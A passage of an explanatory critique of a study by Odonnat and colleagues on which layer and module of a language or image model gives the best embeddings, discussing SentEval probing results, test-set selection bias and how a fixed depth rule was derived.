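The rule may not suit SentEval's probing tasks. Most of the 24 tasks it was evaluated on concern topic or sentiment, and the largest gain was on a Polish sentiment task (from 44.3% to 55.2%). The two closest to BShift test whether a sentence in a Scandinavian language is grammatical. Average accuracy on these rose from 50.2% to 50.5% and from 54.2% to 55.1%, where chance is 50%. A few examples per class are evidently not enough to learn the distinction, so these results are weak evidence of where a model represents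 syntax.

For image models in the same paper, the best module in 65% of cases was instead the activation inside the feedforward network, most often in the last layer. Because this vector is usually longer than the residual stream, Odonnat and colleagues compared it with another vector of the same length from the same network. That other vector did worse than the residual stream, so length alone does not explain the gain.

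### Choosing the best layer on the test data

Odonnat and colleagues call the best combination an "oracle" because they found it by comparing test accuracies, which a user would not have when choosing. The search also slightly favours their main conclusion, because it covers all layers and modules, including the residual stream, so its best result can never be worse than that of the best residual stream layer.

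Picking the highest of many test scores also inflates the result. Suppose that 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 80%. With SentEval's 10,000 test sentences, the standard error is 0.4 points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 80.8% on average. On TREC, with 500 questions and an accuracy of 88%, the same selection would add about three points. Neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but it still favours models with more layers, such as OPT-13b with 40, over models with fewer, such as OPT-125m with 12.

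A fixed rule avoids this search only if it was derived from other data. Odonnat and colleagues derived both the module and the 60% depth from the same nine models and 24 tasks they used to score the rule. A stricter test would derive the rule from two model families and apply it to the third. A rule derived from Llama 3 and Gemma 3 alone would have set the depth at about 50%, well short of the best depth for Qwen3.

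For SentEval's probing tasks, a researcher can choose the layer, module and pooling on the validation sentences, then use the test sentences once. But the best layer may differ between tasks such as tense, tree depth and word content. If a researcher chooses a separate layer for each task, the ten scores describe what probes can find somewhere in the model. A user who needs one embedding for every purpose needs the scores of a single vector on all ten tasks.
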